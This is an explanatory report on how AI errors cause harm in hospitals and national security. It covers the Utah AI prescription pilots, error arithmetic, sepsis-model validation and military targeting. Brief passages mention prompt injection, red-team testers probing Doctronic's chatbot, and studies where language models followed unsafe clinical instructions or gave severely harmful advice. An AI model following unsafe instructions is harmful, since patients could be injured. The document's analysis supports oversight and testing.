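# AI in hospitals and national security: what errors cost, how systems are checked, and who answers for failure

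## What these systems do and what "autonomous" means

Hospitals, armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort and interpret more information than their staff can handle. An AI system is software that turns data, such as a brain scan, a set of blood results or a radar track, into a classification, a prediction, a piece of text or an action. Engineers write some systems as explicit rules. They train others, which means a program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs fit many past examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. US health agencies relied mainly on explicit rules less than a decade ago, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*. They have since moved to trained models that predict, then to generative models that compose text and agents that carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

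A wrong output in these fields can kill or injure a patient, send a missile into the wrong building or get an innocent traveller detained. In most present uses, a doctor, officer or analyst stands between the output and the person it affects. How much they can do in the time available varies greatly between systems. Companies and newspapers call many of these systems "autonomous", but the word is a poor guide to how much a human can intervene.

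### In hospitals

Imaging triage software analyses a scan soon after it is taken and moves it up the radiologist's reading list if it shows signs of a problem such as bleeding in the brain. The radiologist still reads every scan, so if the software misses a bleed, the error delays the reading. Deterioration alerts are for patients already on a ward. A model calculates a risk score from pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and pages a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold set by the hospital.

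Note-writing tools, or "ambient scribes", record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* counted them among the fastest-spreading tools in medicine. Many physicians report less paperwork and burnout, while insurers and regulators worry about inflated bills. Errors in the notes can affect treatment, because a wrong dose in a draft becomes part of the record the next clinician relies on unless the doctor corrects it before signing.

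Other software searches existing records. Jim Hotaling, a surgeon and the chief innovation officer of University of Utah Health, gave an example in FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. A tool flagged information deep in a young patient's file showing that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. Hotaling confirmed the history with the patient, who then received treatment for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem. This is a single anecdote from a launch event, but it illustrates the usual division of labour, in which the software finds something and a doctor checks whether it is true.

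Autonomous retinal screening software gives a result without a specialist reading the photographs first. It checks for damage that diabetes can cause to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, which can eventually lead to blindness. A clinic worker photographs the retina, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being screened again in a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such system in 2018.

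### In armed forces and security agencies

Target identification software searches drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals for objects or people that fit a description, and places the candidates on a map or a list. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine such feeds. Intelligence analysts use related tools to transcribe, translate and summarise more material than any team could read. An analyst can check a summary against the documents it cites, but noticing a document the software left out is much harder.

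Air-defence systems classify radar tracks as friendly, hostile or unknown and assign an interceptor to hostile ones. Watchlist software compares passengers' names, or faces in a camera image, with a list of people an agency wants to stop or question. At borders, automated gates compare a traveller's face with the passport photograph, and risk-scoring programs select travellers for closer inspection. Errors in watchlist and border systems seldom kill, but they may lead to a missed flight, hours of questioning, a refused entry or an arrest.

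### Three degrees of autonomy

A good way to place any of these systems is to suppose that every person involved does nothing, and then to see what happens.

A decision-support system gives a person a recommendation, ranking or alert and leaves the decision to them. A deterioration alert, for example, changes no treatment until a nurse or doctor goes to the bed. They may have anything from minutes to hours, depending on how fast the patient is declining. Target identification works the same way where an analyst must confirm each candidate and a commander must approve the strike. They may have days to decide if the target is a fixed building, but only minutes if it is a moving vehicle.

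Some systems act unless a person stops them, rather than waiting for approval. In automatic mode, a US Patriot air-defence battery launches interceptors at tracks it has classified as incoming missiles. The operator has seconds, or a few minutes at most, to halt an engagement that looks wrong. Utah has authorised pilot programmes for prescriptions that work in a similar way but allow much more time. In their second phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, software may send a refill straight to a pharmacist, who has until the patient collects the medicine to refer it to a physician at the prescribing company.

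When a system acts alone, nobody can stop the step in question. If retinal screening software wrongly clears a patient, for example, the next chance to notice may be the screening a year later, or when the patient's sight begins to fail. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area after launch and dives on radar transmitters that match its stored patterns. Its crew choose the area and time before launch and cannot control it afterwards.

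An autonomous system is one that carries out a consequential step without a person approving it. This definition covers both the Patriot in automatic mode and the Harpy, though official definitions of autonomous weapons set different boundaries. It applies to a step and a setting rather than to a product, since the same Patriot battery becomes decision support when its crew switch it to manual. Reviewing the step afterward doesn't change the classification, because a physician who checks last week's prescriptions can call a patient back but can't prevent the first dose.

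### The Utah prescription pilots

A case in Utah shows how much the label "autonomous" can differ from what a system does in practice. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can together suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time, which officials call a regulatory sandbox. Under such an agreement, the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions with an AI chatbot around the turn of 2026.

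A patient first proves their identity. They must also prove that they are in Utah, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The system checks the prescription history, and the patient answers questions about side effects and changes in health. The system then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list had 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state later removed two of them, butalbital and flecainide.

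In January, Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot as AI renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement", and other outlets used similar words. Yet Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August, seven months in, that the programme was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing the recommendations. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a doctor approving every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. On the available record, then, the system known as the first in America to prescribe on its own has worked as decision support. The company told the Associated Press in the summer that it expected to move soon to fully automated refills (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). That requires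 250 filled prescriptions within a given group of drugs, and the state's approval. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the state.

The published results cover the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and Fierce Healthcare reported 97 per cent as the share in which at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. The higher number deserves less weight, because counting approval by either reviewer can only raise the total. Reviewers thought the system was overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, responded that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well serve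 patients, but the measured agreement rate would then describe an earlier version of the system. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has since begun an independent review.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. A physician had to authorise every refill during that period, so the lack of reported incidents is little evidence of what would happen without one.

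Doctors object that a renewal is also a small medical examination. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that patients who come for a renewal mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then judges whether the drug is the cause. Doctronic's founders reply that many patients go without medicine because getting a prescription is inconvenient, and that their system checks for drug interactions at every renewal. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked for the pilot to be suspended. The state refused, but later set up a joint working group with the board.

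On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. One of them, from the company Nolla Health, goes beyond refills. Its app scores acne from photographs of the face and selects a first-time prescription from a short list of creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, check those for the next 400 patients weekly after they go out, and then sample at least 10 per cent once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explained that, to advance, Nolla must reach 95 per cent agreement with the reviewing physicians and must not miss any case in which the rules require immediate referral.

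### How fast deployment is moving

In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War (called the Department of Defense until late 2025), ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He set up seven priority projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, and wanted suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). Courtney, a Navy officer, pointed out that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. To address such delays, Hegseth created a monthly board with power to waive requirements not set by statute. He judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

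Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies in June to speed up their adoption of AI. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. The United States rarely creates a new command; the previous one was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. These announcements do not show how many systems are in the field, and Courtney's figures on authorisation suggest that practice will lag behind the orders.

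No one can issue such an order to American hospitals, which choose and buy their software separately. AI use at public health agencies gives an indirect measure of growth. The Petrie-Flom Center reported that between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, AI use rose by 148 per cent at the FDA, 87 per cent at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 78 per cent at the agency that runs Medicare and 51 per cent at the National Institutes of Health. These agencies regulate, fund and study care but mostly do not deliver it, so the percentages don't measure adoption in hospitals. Payment may matter more there. In July 2026 the Medicare agency proposed a separate payment category for software-based clinical services, with 21 billing codes that include retinal screening. In Utah, officials asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further pilot proposals, according to slides in the State of Utah's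 *Healthcare AI*.

### Terms for error and responsibility

Suppose 100 patients in a hospital have a bleed in the brain and triage software flags 90 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 90 per cent. Its false positive rate is the share of patients without a bleed that it flags. The base rate is how common the condition or threat is among those screened, and it is far higher for strokes in a stroke unit than for terrorists in an airport queue.

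A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if nobody catches it in time, such as a wrong dose on the chart or a school on a target list. People may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Errors are correlated when they occur together because they share a cause, such as a defect in software that many hospitals run. Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build or test a system and the data it receives after deployment, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or an army moves from desert to forest.

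Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It usually results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use in a stated setting. If harm occurs, accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain the decision and bear consequences for it, while liability is a legal duty to compensate. Redress is the explanation, correction, appeal or compensation that the affected person can obtain. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a system causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

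### How the two domains differ

A hospital can compare what the software predicted with what happened, because a patient has a name, a record and usually a next appointment. Under the Utah agreements, which rely on being able to trace outcomes this way, a physician's name goes on every prescription, the companies report to the state monthly, and patients keep their right to sue for malpractice. A security agency often can't trace outcomes like this. The people its errors hurt are often foreigners or others with no standing in the agency, and secrecy may prevent them from learning that software was involved. The agency may not learn of the error either. An officer who questions a wrongly flagged traveller can discover the mistake within the hour, but an air force that strikes a misidentified house in enemy territory may never be able to send anyone to look.

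Armed forces also intend to hurt some people. An injury caused by a hospital system is always a failure, but a weapon that kills may have done what its operators wanted. Whether the killing was an error depends on who died and what the attackers knew.

In war, opponents try to make these systems fail by building decoys, jamming sensors and disguising vehicles. Courtney noted that in the defence authorisation act signed in December 2025, the US Congress listed threats to the models themselves, including tampering and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will process. Medical systems face less deliberate opposition, but critics of the Doctronic pilot feared that people with addictions would trick the chatbot into supplying drugs, and outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Utah Office of Artificial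 Intelligence Policy judged that the system's guardrails, including a hard block on controlled substances, substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

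## How a small error rate becomes large harm

An error rate alone gives little idea of how much damage a system will do. Software that is wrong once in 200 cases may do almost no harm in one hospital and a great deal in another, depending on how many cases it handles and what happens after a mistake. A simple formula brings these factors together:

Expected harm = decisions × harmful error rate × share not intercepted × average harm

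The harmful error rate is the share of decisions that would hurt someone if nobody stepped in. The share not intercepted is the fraction of those errors that people and other safeguards fail to catch. Average harm measures severity and only makes sense for harms of a similar kind, so it is better to count deaths and missed flights separately.

Speed tends to raise two of these terms, because a faster system makes more decisions and leaves people less time to catch each bad one. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the 2026 air campaign against Iran, US Central Command used the language model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one target every 86 seconds, though many analysts can work in parallel. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. At an illustrative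 error rate of 1 per cent, 130 strikes would have hit the wrong place.

Errors do more harm on average when they cannot be reversed. A border agency can release a wrongly detained traveller, but nobody can undo a strike. Slow detection adds to the number of bad decisions, because a system with an unnoticed defect keeps making the same error.

### A better average and a worse bad year

Suppose 1,000 clinicians together make 5 million decisions a year and get 1 per cent wrong, which is 50,000 errors. One AI system making the same decisions with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would make 25,000. If reviewers miss 20 per cent of these, 5,000 reach patients. Pharmacists and nurses also catch many of the clinicians' errors. If they too miss 20 per cent, 10,000 of those errors reach patients, and the AI system halves the harm.

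Now suppose an update makes the system get the dose wrong for every patient with weak kidneys. These patients account for 2 per cent of decisions. If nobody notices for a year, the defect adds about 100,000 errors.

| | Errors in a year | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clinicians | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| One system, normal year | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| One system, year with the defect | about 125,000 | about 25,000 |

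The clinicians would hardly ever have such a year. If their errors were independent of one another, their total would usually be within about 200 of 10,000. Real clinicians' errors are less independent than that, because clinicians learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, but a single fault cannot easily reach all 1,000 of them overnight.

The system may still be the better choice. If a defect like this occurs one year in 20, it adds an average of 1,000 errors a year that reach patients, bringing the average to 6,000, well below the clinicians' 10,000. But a hospital that has planned for the average would not be ready for the 25,000 errors in a year with the defect. The harm depends greatly on how soon someone notices. If staff found the defect after a week, it would have caused about 1,900 errors, and fewer than 400 would have reached patients.

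A single defect has already disrupted hospitals across the US, though it was in security software rather than AI. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, which the researchers detected because they were already scanning hospital networks from outside for ransomware attacks. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and systems for viewing scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. The network scans can't show whether any patient came to harm. An outage is also easier to notice than a wrong dose, because a wrong dose looks like any other dose on the chart.

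Each hospital may have good reason to buy the most accurate system, even if every hospital then buys the same one. Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed this problem mathematically in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would.

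Using several suppliers, or having a second model check the first, gives less protection if different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model used to mark the others' answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it shared some of their mistakes.

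*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) pointed out that counting suppliers may overstate how independent their models are. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of advanced models on its most highly classified networks in May 2026. That makes it less dependent on any one company, but probably doesn't give it eight independent opinions.

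Extra copies of a single model add very little independent information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies answering forecasting questions. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

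There is some dispute about how to measure this. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) showed that the excess agreement between models can almost disappear if the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence, or a different set of models and questions. Two models may make the same mistake because the question would mislead almost anyone. But the reason matters little to a hospital, which needs to know how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes on the hospital's patients.

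### Rare threats and false alarms

A system can be right about nearly everyone it screens and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose an agency screens 10 million people for a threat present in 1 in 100,000, so there are 100 true cases. With a sensitivity of 99 per cent, the software finds 99 of them. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 100,000 of the other 9,999,900 people. Only about 0.1 per cent of its flags are right, or one in a thousand. The general formula is:

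Share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the same software screened 1,000 patients in a stroke unit where one in ten had a bleed, it would find 99 of the 100 bleeds and raise 9 false alarms, so 92 per cent of its flags would be right. The security agency's false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000 for even half of its flags to be right. Higher sensitivity would hardly help, because the software already finds all but one of the true cases.

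If each false alarm led to an hour of questioning, 100,000 of them would occupy roughly 60 full-time officers for a year. The harm to the people they question is harder to measure, and it is much greater if the agency does more than ask questions.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced this kind of problem in Pakistan. Slides dated June 2012, leaked and published in 2015 as the NSA's *SKYNET*, described a program that searched about 55 million phone identifiers for people whose phone use resembled that of known couriers. In one test, the NSA reported a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent at a setting that missed half of the couriers. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that this rate could mean about 99,000 wrong flags across 55 million people. The NSA also claimed a rate of 0.008 per cent in certain instances, which would still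 mean 4,400 wrong flags. The program apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report.

Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* cautioned that outsiders don't know what the NSA did with the results, so these numbers don't show how many people came to harm. The slides also ranked the phones. An agency that followed up only the top 500 would never look at most of the 99,000, though it would miss any courier further down the list.

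### Tight coupling

In the examples so far, each error harms one patient or traveller. Failures can also spread from one part of an organisation to another. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how this happens and called the result a "normal accident".

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explained that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is complexity, meaning that the parts can affect each other in ways nobody anticipated. The other is tight coupling, meaning that the steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, with little slack and no easy substitute if something fails. At Three Mile Island, operators could easily have handled any of four failures separately, but the four interacted and produced misleading readings. A university is just as complex in Perrow's sense but loosely coupled, because it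 can find a substitute for an absent teacher or put off a decision. Perrow argued that accidents in systems with both properties will be rare, but that no amount of effort can rule them out. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* applied his framework to AI systems and described them as already highly complex and becoming more so.

Perrow named hospitals among the systems his theory covers, but they fit it only in part. They are complex, but not always tightly coupled. When ransomware hit Dax General Hospital in France, the hospital lost the digital records that showed which instruments were sterile and had to cancel operations, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. Staff at other hospitals described on social media how cyberattacks had disabled blood refrigerators, pagers and door locks. Yet being able to postpone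 an operation implies fairly loose coupling, and much hospital work can wait a few hours or go back to paper, though emergency surgery and stroke care can't. If hospitals adopt AI and stop keeping the staff and paper procedures they would fall back on, the coupling could tighten in the rest of their work too.

Watchlist screening at an airport allows even more opportunity to correct an error, because an officer can hold a traveller while a colleague checks the identity by another method. Its harm comes mainly from the number of false alarms. In target selection, the opportunity to correct an error depends on the time available. Planners have much less time in a campaign that strikes hundreds of targets a day than when the target is a fixed building.

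Missile defence is the clearest case of tight coupling, with seconds to act and often only one way to do it. Its best-known failure came in 1991, when a Patriot battery did not intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a timing error in the Patriot software that made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew of the problem and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without a restart. Tight coupling helps to explain why nobody could correct the error as the missile approached, but the error was preventable, so the failure was not a normal accident.

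Perrow thought most accidents were preventable failures of single components, and he blamed Chernobyl and Bhopal on avoidable mistakes. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts were more optimistic about complex systems. They studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few errors, according to AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), and their approach stresses training and learning from experience. Health researchers cite this work more often than Perrow's, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019). But Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons and found Perrow's the better guide. He also argued that safety devices can cause accidents. The CrowdStrike outage is an example, because hospitals had installed that software for protection.

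### The cost of delay

Testing takes time, and people die while a useful system waits for approval. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because of a missed or late diagnosis. The researchers multiplied the number of cases of 15 dangerous diseases by error and harm rates from earlier research, then scaled the result up to all diseases. Their plausible range is 598,000 to just over a million, and more conservative assumptions gave 549,000.

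Software that prevented 1 per cent of this harm would spare about 8,000 people a year. If a regulator delays it for a year, those people are hurt, and their families will probably never learn that software might have helped. A patient whom an approved system kills is much easier to identify. Regulators and hospitals therefore have a reason to be more cautious than is good for patients.

In the earlier example, the system spares 5,000 patients a year from harm, so each month of further testing means about 420 more patients are harmed. The kidney defect would harm an extra 20,000 if it went unnoticed for a year. A month of testing is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a defect by more than about 2 percentage points, while a full year of testing would have to lower it by 25. The case for waiting depends on how much the tests are likely to find and how quickly staff would notice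 the defect without them.

The figure of 795,000 measures the size of the problem but not how much of it AI would solve. It also leaves out harm from unnecessary tests and treatment, which a more sensitive system could increase. To show that delay is causing deaths, supporters of a particular system need trials that compare patients' health with and without it and count harm from false alarms as well as from missed cases.

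Hegseth made the military version of the argument in a January 2026 speech, repeating his memorandum's claim that moving slowly endangers the country more than imperfect alignment does (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). Alignment here means how closely a system's behavior matches what people want from it. In the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he called military AI a race that the side with the faster learning cycle will win, and told the department to give operators new tools and collect their feedback within days.

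Hegseth's case for speed is strong. A force that takes an hour longer to find a missile launcher may lose people to it. If slowness loses a war, or encourages an enemy to start one, the deaths could far outnumber those from targeting errors. The Patriot failure also supports his point, since a quicker update might have saved the 28 soldiers killed in Dhahran.

But neither the speech nor the memorandum included an estimate of either risk. To support the claim, the department would have to show how much a given delay reduces military advantage, and whether an opponent could exploit it. At a May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), one speaker put China 6 to 12 months behind the United States. If that is right, a month of testing uses up between a twelfth and a sixth of the lead, a real loss but not obviously a decisive one.

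Exercises could provide better evidence. Hegseth announced quarterly combat trials with AI-coordinated swarms. These trials could compare well-tested systems with hastily fielded ones and count the mistaken attacks by each. The measures requested in the memorandum cover deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, but do not include a count of harmful errors. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects and said nothing about their status.

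They also argued that haste can be self-defeating, because troops will avoid a system if nobody has worked out how it fails. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University similarly said in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. Hegseth's plan to learn through rapid use depends on someone noticing the errors. But when the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

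## Hospital AI: recorded failures and measured benefits

Hospitals can trace what happens to their patients, so medicine has much better evidence than the armed forces on how AI fails and when it helps. Injuries to individual patients become known mainly through incident reports and lawsuits, such as those over the TruDi surgical navigation system and the nH Predict insurance tool. Neither source gives an error rate, because neither shows how many patients the software served without trouble.

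Studies that report rates measure different things. A system may be more accurate than a doctor, or save the doctor time, without making any patient healthier.

### Sepsis alerts at new hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Like other alerts that warn when a patient may be getting worse, it helps clinicians make decisions.

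In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. According to the records, 2,552 patients developed sepsis, and the model had flagged 843 of them beforehand, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It raised alerts during 18 per cent of all stays, and about seven in eight of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

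Doctors often recognise sepsis without help, so a missed alert does not necessarily mean a missed diagnosis. An alert also adds little if the doctor has already started treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in good time, or 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis.

A common summary of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, and outside evaluations of it ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

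Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggested several causes, including the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise after that suspicion rather than before it. This can make a model look accurate in the developer's tests even though it gives ward staff little new information.

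Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that each hospital trains this version on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, and it outperformed the original at all four. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

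| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The differences in threshold matter most to a hospital about to start using the model. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the most reliable flags, because its base rate was under 2 per cent, compared with more than 6 per cent in Oregon.

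These results also leave out patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 per cent.

Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The study measured the alerts' accuracy but did not test whether they saved lives. According to Epic, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan results.

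A Google mammography system had a similar problem in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, it found more cancers than the first radiologist to read them, with a sensitivity of 54 per cent against 44, but raised slightly more false alarms. Researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that this trial run revealed a distribution shift and that the system needed a new threshold. A screening service that relied on the first study alone would have started with the wrong threshold.

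Published averages are a weak guide to how well AI will perform in a new screening programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined results for AI systems reading mammograms alone and found an average AUC of about 0.89, but a new programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96.

### A badly chosen target

Tests like these compare a model's predictions with the outcome its developers chose, so a model can pass and still do harm if the developers chose the wrong outcome.

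Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found the best-known example. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for programmes offering extra help, such as more nursing time. The developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs well, but the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

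Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The algorithm only proposed candidates for a programme, and the study measured who would get help without measuring how it affected their health.

The researchers found this fault because they had laboratory results and diagnoses for the same patients and compared the scores with them. Comparing predicted with actual costs would not have exposed it.

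### Language models that follow unsafe instructions

Language models generate text from patterns they learned in training. Unlike with sepsis models, which produce a number, people can give them instructions, and some of those will be wrong. A study led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, tested how 20 language models respond to an unsafe clinical instruction.

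According to Market Business News, the researchers used 601 cases: 501 variations on 50 invented templates and 100 cases from a database of real hospital records. Each model chose between potentially harmful and safe actions, with no clinician involved. Sometimes the researchers added a short safety reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else. Models picked a harmful action 16.6 per cent of the time without the reminder and 10.1 per cent of the time with it, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

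The researchers also repeated each test in groups of ten identical runs. In about 80 per cent of the groups, the model gave the same category of answer every time. In the rest, the category varied, sometimes between safe and harmful. A hospital that tries a dangerous request once and gets a safe answer therefore can't assume that the model will answer safely the next time.

Neither percentage estimates the risk to patients in a working hospital, and the paper disclaims any such estimate. The main reason is that the researchers supplied the unsafe instructions. On a ward, the harm also depends on how often staff give unsafe instructions and how often someone catches the resulting action. If one instruction in 1,000 were unsafe, then at the study's rates a model would choose a harmful action about 17 times in 100,000 instructions without the reminder and 10 times with it. If pharmacists and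 nurses caught 80 per cent of those actions, about three would reach patients without the reminder and two with it. If one instruction in 100 were unsafe, these counts would be ten times higher, and nobody has measured which assumption is closer to reality.

The test also differs from use on a ward because clinicians don't usually offer a model a menu of actions, and a commercial product may have safeguards that the tested models lacked. A reminder could also make a model question safe orders, so a hospital would need to count the resulting delays. The study is better evidence that the wording of a system's standing instructions affects safety, and that hospitals should test the wording along with the model.

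### Errors in advice and in notes

A model can also give bad advice when nobody has asked for anything unsafe. In a study released in January 2026, researchers at Stanford and Harvard tested 31 language models on 100 real consultation cases from ten medical specialties. According to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, the models' recommendations risked severe harm in up to 22.2 per cent of cases. The best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made more than 40, a count higher than 22.2 presumably because one case can contain several errors. Real cases are closer to practice than multiple-choice questions, but the study didn't include a doctor deciding whether to follow the models' advice.

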